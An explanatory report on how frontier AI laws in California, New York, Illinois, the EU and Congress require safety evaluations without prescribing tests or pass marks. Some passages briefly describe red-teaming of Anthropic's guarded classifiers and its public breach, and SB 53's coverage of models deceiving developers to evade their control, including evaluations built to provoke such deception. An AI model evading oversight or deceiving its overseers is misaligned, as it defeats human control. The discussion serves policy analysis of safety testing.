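# How frontier AI laws require testing without naming the tests

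## The laws, the tests, and what it would mean to name one

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the Washington think tank AEI, finds that all three include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union put comparable duties into its AI Act of 2024. The US Congress is considering several bills but has passed no comprehensive AI law. Legislators wrote these measures with a short list of disasters in mind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and nearly all the measures require developers to find out whether their models could contribute to one. None of the measures specifies which test to run or what result is good enough.

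Coverage depends first on the size of the training run. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards that total. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer knows the figure before the model exists. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider that kind of foreseeability when it recommends changes to the definitions each year from 2027.

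The large developers must look for catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind. They must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce this risk in general. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

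### Kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers' documents repeatedly mention three kinds, as well as capability thresholds, which people often discuss alongside evaluations but which are not evaluations themselves.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models by score. Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University published in August 2024, consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The model gets access to a computer, looks for a weakness in some piece of software, and solves the task if it recovers and submits a hidden string of characters. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and two laboratories should get roughly the same score from the same model if they allow it the same tools and number of attempts. The score is harder to apply to real attacks, because a real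 target, unlike a competition puzzle, may not have a solution.

Red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, means trying to make a model produce harmful output or behave dangerously. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited outsiders to extract answers to ten forbidden questions from a specially guarded model. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found one method that worked for all ten. When Anthropic later put a version of the system online, the public broke through it within a week. A clean red-teaming result therefore depends on who tried and how long they had as much as on the model.

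Trials with human participants measure whether a model makes people better at something dangerous. OpenAI (2024), in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It gave half of each group the internet and the other half the internet plus its GPT-4 model, and graded their written answers on the steps of making a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Such trials come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they are slow and expensive, and this one included no lab work.

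A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Evaluations provide evidence of whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, places a model at its "High" level in biology if the model could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. That definition includes no score, so someone at the company has to decide whether the benchmark results, red-teaming reports and trials, taken together, show meaningful help. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds, but lets them set the levels.

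### Five ways to write a testing duty

The five forms of testing duty below are ordered by how much choice of method a legislator leaves to developers, from very little to a great deal. The sample clauses are invented for illustration.

The most specific form is a named test with a pass mark: *"No developer shall deploy a frontier model that solves more than 20 of the 40 tasks in Cybench."* Drink-driving limits work this way. Because the test measures a dangerous ability, a low score is a pass, the reverse of how people usually read a benchmark. A developer can get a low score by making a half-hearted effort, so the clause would also have to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, and whether the tester switches off the model's safeguards. Once the drafter has settled those details, anyone with access to the model can check compliance. However, if the test becomes outdated,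 only the legislature can replace it.

Alternatively, the statute can cite a technical standard, as in this example, which uses a fictional one: *"A developer shall evaluate each frontier model for cyberattack capability in accordance with Standard 1234, 2027 edition."* Product-safety laws often do this, which leaves the details to engineers rather than politicians. The drafter must choose between a fixed edition, which becomes outdated just as a named test does, and the standard "as amended from time to time", which lets the standards body change the law without a vote. Courts in some American states have objected to the second option when the standards body is private. SB 53 mentions national and international standards, but it only requires developers to describe how they incorporate them, not to follow any particular standard.

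A "state of the art" clause ties the duty to the best current practice in the field: *"A developer shall evaluate each frontier model using methods that reflect the state of the art at the time of the evaluation."* The duty changes with the science, so nobody has to amend the law. The drawback is that someone has to determine what the state of the art is, which specialists disagree about, and the developer may learn the regulator's view only after the model is on the market. Article 55 of the EU AI Act uses this form.

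Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning what a sensible person would do in the same situation. A clause using it could read: *"A developer shall take reasonable care to find out, before deployment, whether a frontier model could materially help a person to cause mass casualties."* A judge or jury would weigh how likely and how grave the harm was against the burden of looking for it. If the best method is very costly and adds little, a sensible developer might skip it, but a developer bound by a state-of-the-art clause might not be free to. SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, relied on reasonable care.

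The least specific form requires the developer to write its own procedure and follow it: *"A developer shall publish a written procedure for testing its frontier models for catastrophic risk, and shall follow it."* Breach is comparatively easy to establish, because the enforcer can compare the company's conduct with its own document. But a developer can satisfy the clause by following a weak procedure. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it take this form.

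This order is not a ranking from strict to lenient. Every developer might easily pass a named test with a low pass mark, while an open-ended duty of care, backed by large damages, might lead a company's lawyers to insist on months of extra testing. Legislators also combine the forms. SB 1047 required each developer to write its own testing procedure and held that procedure to a standard of reasonable care.

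### The measures in December 2026

The table lists the main measures. If a law has two tiers of duty, the last column describes the testing duty on the higher tier.

| Measure | Date | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | How it specifies testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of large fine-tuned versions | Reasonable care, applied to the developer's own written procedure |
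| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adopted June 2024 | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | State of the art |
| RAISE Act, first version, New York | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Replaced by the 2026 amendment before enforcement began | Developers of frontier models that had spent over $100 million on computing to train them | Own written procedure, with a ban on deployment at unreasonable risk (close to reasonable care) |
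| SB 53, California | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Own procedure |
| S. 2938, US Senate | Introduced September 2025 | Not enacted | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | None of the five: a Department of Energy programme would test |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As SB 53, with an exemption for universities | Own procedure |
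| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Enacted; first duties from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As SB 53 | Own procedure, with a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US House | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duty above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Own procedure, above minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set |

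Only two of these measures, SB 53 and the EU AI Act, bind any developer as the year ends. The same archive holds the text of SB 1047, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It is still useful because it went further on testing than the law that replaced it.

New York's legislature passed its law in 2025 and amended it the next spring. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes three changes. The amendment replaced a definition of "large" based on computing with California's revenue threshold, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The framework duty now matches California's.

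Illinois copied most of this scheme. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, the state's SB 315 is the first American law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act rather than testing the model, and the developer still chooses the tests.

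The federal entries are the least settled. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They then split the draft up by committee, and the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce as a separate bill (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Its fate matters for the state laws in the table because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. Trahan has since changed course, and on 19 November she released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Ten days later, the full text was still not public (Broadband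 Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses and would need to be reintroduced.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many other proposals in Washington that take different approaches. Among them, Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI.

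Nothing in the table takes the first form, a named test with a pass mark. The usual explanation is that tests change faster than statutes. AEI's survey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers and so has a stake in the answer, praised the FRONTIER Act for not fixing one testing method in law. Cybench shows how quickly a test can become outdated. It came out in August 2024, the month California's legislature passed SB 1047, and the best model tested then solved fewer than one in five of its tasks without help. In February 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score close to 100 per cent and described the company's cyber evaluations as saturated. If the legislature had written the specimen clause above into SB 1047, within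 eighteen months the law would have required a test that could no longer distinguish between strong models.

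## Fixing what the tests must find out

A law that names no test still narrows the choice of tests by defining the harm they must look for. SB 53 gives a developer no reason to measure whether its model discriminates against job applicants, because discrimination is not among the routes to catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act gives the developer some reason to do so, because its recitals mention harmful bias.

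### Four definitions of harm

The American definitions combine an amount of damage with a list of ways a model might cause it. The table compares the definitions in SB 1047 and SB 53, both in AGORA's archive; the first version of the RAISE Act, printed as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); and the EU definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

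| | SB 1047: critical harm | RAISE Act, first version: critical harm | SB 53: catastrophic risk | EU AI Act: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Mass casualties (no number given) or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Significant impact" on the EU market; no figure |
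| One event or many | A series of cyberattacks counts together | Not specified | A single incident | Effects that can spread at scale |
| Routes | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; serious crime by a model under limited human oversight; anything comparably grave | CBRN weapon; serious crime by a model without meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Open, from public health to fundamental rights |
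| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it elsewhere | No exclusion | Excluded if available in substantially similar form outside foundation models | No exclusion, but the risk must be specific to the most capable models |

The wording of California's SB 53 (2025) has become the usual one in the United States. New York's 2026 amendment to its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) replaces the state's earlier definition with SB 53's. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), a Future of Privacy Forum chart, lists the two definitions as identical. Illinois uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act also uses them (U.S. House of Representatives,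 *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

The routes to harm matter more to a tester than the totals. Suppose a criminal asks a model how to attack a power grid, then carries out the attack himself using its advice. SB 1047 covered this case because its cyber route included models that provided "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the criminal's attack probably falls outside it. SB 1047 would have given developers a reason to measure how much their models help human hackers. Under SB 53, they can concentrate in cyber tests on what a model does unaided.

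The words "single incident" also narrow what the tests must look for. If a model ran thousands of small frauds that together cost $1 billion, a developer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident and that none came near the limit.

SB 1047 also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. This would have protected the public against dangers that legislators had not thought of, but nobody can design a test for an unnamed harm, and a developer could not have known when it had looked for enough of them.

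New York's first version had no exclusion for public information but limited the developer's responsibility in another way. Harm that a person did with a model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer would have needed to find out what people were likely to do with its model as well as what the model could do. Gluck notes that the amended Act drops these conditions.

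The EU definition is much broader. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, lists risks that include weapons development, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. The code of practice reduces these to four categories that every signatory must assess: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer who tests only to comply with California's law could leave out manipulation.

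*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) shows how directly such a list can shape testing. It sorts existing benchmarks under the code's four categories and runs 1,188 test items from 19 of them on 18 models. Each item appears in its original form, reworded, and in a richer scenario where the model acts as an agent. The dashboard can grade a model by its average or worst result, and the Act does not specify which of the two a regulator should consider.

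### Three phrases in SB 53

"Expert-level assistance" calls for a comparison with experts, but SB 53 does not say what to compare. A tester could put the same questions to the model and to specialists, then have other specialists mark the answers. Many models would already qualify by that measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The tester could also compare two groups of novices, one using the model and the other consulting a human specialist. This second test costs far more, but it is closer to the ordinary meaning of "assistance", because a correct answer is of little use to someone who does not know what to ask or cannot carry out the instructions.

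Gluck calls expert-level assistance a relatively high standard. OpenAI's "High" level in biology is lower, requiring meaningful help to a novice, so a model could reach it without meeting the statutory standard. SB 53 also doesn't specify whose expertise counts, and the expertise of a doctoral student in virology would be a much lower standard than that of a retired weapons scientist.

To apply the exclusion for public information, testers need a control group that has the internet but not the model, as in OpenAI's 2024 trial. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document sympathetic to that bill, says the bill's similar exclusion limits it to "marginal risks". It adds that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's act, which is the test for a "but-for" cause.

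The exact wording determines what the control group may use. SB 53 does not count information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", so the control group should have no chatbot. A developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. SB 1047, in AGORA's copy, did not count information available from anything other than a *covered* model. A model below the bill's size limit would have counted as an outside source, so the control group could have used one. As small models improved, large ones could have become more dangerous without adding to the risk as the bill defined it.

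The form of the information also matters under SB 53. A model might combine facts scattered over fifty papers into one procedure and then correct the user's mistakes. The developer could argue that every fact was already public, and California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could answer that the procedure was not. A control group helps here too, because it shows whether people can in practice assemble the facts themselves.

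SB 53 covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," so developers need tests in which the model acts alone. The tester gives the model a goal, a computer and some tools, then records how far it gets and how often a person has to step in. Cybench works this way when the tester gives no hints. SB 53 lists more than hacking, so a developer testing for the whole list would also need simulated cases of extortion and theft by deception. Cases with a little supervision are harder. If a criminal picks the target, starts the model and checks on it twice a day, SB 1047's phrase "limited human oversight" would fairly clearly cover him. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide whether two checks a day are meaningful oversight.

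SB 53's third route, a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, calls for tests that give the model an opportunity to deceive the people in charge of it. Developers must report a safety incident when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Without that exception, companies would have to report to the state when their tests succeeded in provoking such deception, which would give them a reason not to run them.

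### A laboratory trial with no pass mark

Hong and colleagues ran a trial that fits SB 53's wording on public information unusually well. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a virus used in gene therapy.

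The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked language models on their devices and on the network. Neither group received any laboratory training except in safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

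Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent of those without, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

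Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore cannot rule out that the models hinder novices, or that they more than double novices' chances of success, although the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85 per cent.

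No statute settles whether such a result is a pass, and SB 53 leaves the thresholds to each company. If a legislature had set the threshold at "no statistically significant increase in the number of people who complete the task", the models would have passed. But the researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on the core sequence. They had expected far more people to finish, 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group. A developer could satisfy such a rule by running trials too small to detect a real increase.

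If the rule had instead required developers to show that their models do *not* double a novice's success rate, the same models would fail, because the interval runs up to 2.62. The two rules differ in who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Choosing between them is a political decision that more data would make easier but would not remove. The legislature would also have to decide whether to measure success on the whole sequence or on each task, and how large an increase is too large. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, so a drafter in 2025 had no accepted figure to use.

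Even with a figure, someone would have to connect the laboratory result to the harm in the statute. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to join the steps into one project. No group worked with a human specialist, so the trial cannot show whether the models' help was expert-level. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since people are becoming better at using these systems and newer biology tools make fewer mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three model companies belong, helped fund the trial. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

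### Where the EU Act mentions benchmarks

The EU AI Act does mention benchmarks, but in the rules that decide which models are subject to the heavier duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with tools "including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

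The Commission can also designate a model that falls below that line, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, the size and quality of its training data, the number of its users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one criterion concerns computing power.

Unlike a safety test, a benchmark in this role helps to establish whether a model is as capable as the best ones. A test of general reasoning or mathematics could do that without covering anything dangerous. A high score is not a failure, but it brings the model under the testing duty in Article 55, which does not prescribe any benchmark.

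The same paper interprets Article 51 as covering a model only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. If that interpretation is right, a provider could accept that its model is among the most capable and still contest the classification by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk. Safety test results would then matter before the duty to run the tests had clearly begun.

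### Models that nobody has to test

Coverage limits decide who must look for these harms, and critics have objected to them since SB 1047. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it targeted, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later, the legislature partly conceded the point in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

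Defenders of the limits reply that they are easy to check in advance from a company's training plans and accounts. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer limits that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A limit based on dangerous capabilities would match the harm more closely, but developers would have to test every model to find out which ones the law required them to test. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act takes a middle position. It treats computing power as one approximation of capability and calls for the limit to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

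This reply is stronger for computing power than for revenue. Under SB 53, a company with a frontier model and less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only a basic transparency report, with details such as the release date and intended uses. A well-funded start-up could therefore release a model as capable as its rivals' without having to publish any test results. The legislature's stated reason for the lighter rule, to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, would not apply to such a start-up.

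The models that the computing limit covers will also change over time. Crowell & Moring's Illinois alert cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. If those projections hold, a fixed limit will cover many models that are no longer at the frontier.

In 2025, New York tried to close a gap left by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. This can reproduce much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The RAISE Act, as first printed in the State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version that passed covered distilled models only if they cost more than $5 million to make.

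A reader's comment on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, the blogger Zvi's close reading of the bill, explained why the rule on distilled models needed a minimum spend. Without one, the bill could have covered a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on its own specialised models and whose intern then spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling a large public one. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign*, run by a coalition that promotes open-source AI, objected to the rule even with the minimum, arguing that developers who release their models openly cannot assess every smaller model that others might distil from them. California's SB 53 has no rule on distilled models, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* observes, and New York lost its own when it adopted California's definitions.

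Specialised biology models are a harder gap to close. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that generates new proteins, meets many of the criteria that the EU Act associates with systemic risk. But those criteria apply only to "general-purpose" models, which the Act describes as displaying significant generality and performing a wide range of distinct tasks. The text doesn't make clear whether designing many kinds of protein is a wide range of tasks or a single task. SB 53 has the same difficulty, because it covers only models designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Lowering the computing limit would not bring in a model that fails the generality requirement.

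## Requiring a testing procedure under a duty of care: SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to write down, before training began, how they would test the model. Before putting the finished model to use, they would have had to assess it and keep a record of the tests. The provisions below come from the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses approved, as AGORA reproduces it. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, after ten rounds of amendment.

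### The written procedure

Section 22603(a)(3) required each developer to adopt a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model, or a derivative of it, posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A derivative is a copy of the model, including one that has been modified or combined with other software. A sensible choice of tests would have met that standard even if better tests existed.

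The procedure also had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". Suppose only a filter stops a model from helping with a weapon. Testing with the filter on measures what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while measuring what a thief who had stolen it could get requires switching the filter off. The bill did not specify which test to run, but its rules on later modification gave developers a strong reason to run both.

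Those rules required the protocol to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of "post-training modification". The term covered fine-tuning (further training on new data), giving the model new tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. The protocol also had to address the possibility that somebody would use the model to make such changes or to create another covered model. A tester might fine-tune a copy, connect it to tools that the commercial product lacks, and run the same tests on each version. Because people can modify a model in countless ways, a developer would have had to rely on the reasonable care standard to justify ending the tests.

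In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that developers could vouch for modified models. It noted that the original developer stayed responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made it a covered model. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer. A trivial amount of fine-tuning might therefore invalidate the developer's test results.

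The enrolled bill did not resolve this. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less was not a derivative. The requirement to test for later modification had no such minimum.

Another clause required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise to "red-team the model thoroughly" would not have met this standard, because nobody could tell whether the developer had kept it. A developer could have met it by promising that twenty biologists with doctorates would each spend forty hours attacking the model before release. Without this clause, auditors would have had little to check in the yearly outside audits that the bill also required.

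The developer then had to implement the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review the protocol each year in light of the model's capabilities and industry practice. It also had to publish a copy, redacted to protect trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

### Assessment, records and the ban on release

The duties in section 22603(b) applied before a developer released a covered model or used it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that used a new covered model to work on its own software would therefore have had to assess it first, even if no customer had access.

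The developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Section 22603(c) then prohibited the developer from using or releasing the model if there was an *unreasonable risk* that it would do so. Tests measure capability more directly than risk, which also depends on who will have access and how well the safeguards hold. A developer could therefore have lawfully released a model capable of helping to make a weapon if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The bill set no numerical threshold for either standard, and the developer made the first judgment itself. As the committee pointed out, the bill did not create a licensing system.

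The record-keeping clause was more exact. It required the developer to record the specific tests used in the assessment and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep the record for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. For a benchmark, the developer would have to record the version of the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts. For a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, the record would have to include how the researchers chose their participants and judged their samples, and replicating the trial would take another eight weeks in a laboratory.

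These records would not have been public. The bill gave independent researchers no right to see them or to rerun the tests, and anyone who tried to rerun them would also have needed access to the model, perhaps with its safeguards off. The attorney general would have received a summary in a statement signed by a senior executive, due within 30 days of a model's first use or release and every year afterwards. The executive would have had to give the outcome of the assessment, describe the testing behind it, and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm.

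The clause covered only tests "used in the assessment", so a developer that ran ten tests and based its assessment on six had no express duty to record the other four. Discarding a bad result could still have counted against it, because a court could consider how rigorously the developer had investigated and documented the risks.

### How a court would have judged care

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

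For a safety test, P is the amount by which running the test and acting on the result would lower the probability of harm. Suppose a test costs $2 million and the harm would be $500 million, the bill's threshold for damage. If the test would lower the probability of harm by one in a thousand, it would save $500,000 on average, and the developer could reasonably skip it. If it would lower the probability by one in a hundred, it would save $5 million, and skipping it would be negligent. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to say which case applies, so the formula identifies what a court has to weigh but does little to determine whether skipping a test was negligent.

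Section 22606(b) gave courts more practical questions. In deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, a court would consider:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks.

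All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", and the bill gave them no weights. One company might promise three easy tests and run all of them, while its competitors run twelve. Another might promise twelve demanding tests but run only ten to meet a launch date. Under the bill, a court could have found that the second company took more care, even though it broke its promise. The court could also have held the missing tests against that company, particularly if one of them would have revealed the danger.

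Much of what the standard required would have depended on comparison with other developers. The public protocols would have shown companies roughly what their competitors did, although redactions might have hidden the most useful details. Matching competitors would not have been a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand, who also wrote that decision, held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same logic, AI developers could all be careless if they all skipped a cheap and informative test.

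Under SB 1047, the attorney general could recover a civil penalty only if a violation had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's minimum cost of $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. If a developer's tests were careless but had led to no harm or imminent threat, the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, such as an order to test the model properly.

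### How the testing clauses changed from February to September

The first draft was a good deal more specific about testing than the enrolled bill. The table compares four versions.

| Version | Standard the developer had to meet | Testing content of the protocol | Role of outside guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced 7 February 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take on the full set of duties | Specific tests, and the results that would be sufficient | Implement all "covered guidance" |
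| Amended 16 April | Same, but the developer could choose whether to seek the exemption | Same | Implement all covered guidance, more narrowly defined |
| Committee version, 18 June | Reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk | Specific tests that would be sufficient | Term deleted |
| Enrolled | Reasonable care | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk | Consider industry practice and official guidance |

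The February 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modification. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the other duties. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than an existing model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The draft did not name the benchmarks, but scores on general performance tests could determine whether a developer had to do detailed safety testing.

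Any other developer had to write its own protocol, specifying in advance the tests and the results that would be good enough. The tests had to include fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. After training the model, the developer would run the tests. If the results allowed it to make the determination after all, it would send its methods and results to the state.

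The February draft also defined "covered guidance" broadly. It included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. It also included the testing procedures of comparable developers, practices generally recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits, and applicable standards from standards bodies. Developers would have had to implement all of it, so a new test could have become compulsory without a vote if academics had come to agree on it.

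Another clause in that draft made developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable weaknesses in their testing. A weakness counted as foreseeable if any developer of a comparable model had already identified it, even if that developer had not published the finding. A company could therefore have lost its exemption by relying on a test that a competitor privately knew to be flawed.

The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. It protected developers that claimed the exemption by honest mistake if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied. It also removed the standards bodies and the academic and nonprofit experts from the definition of covered guidance.

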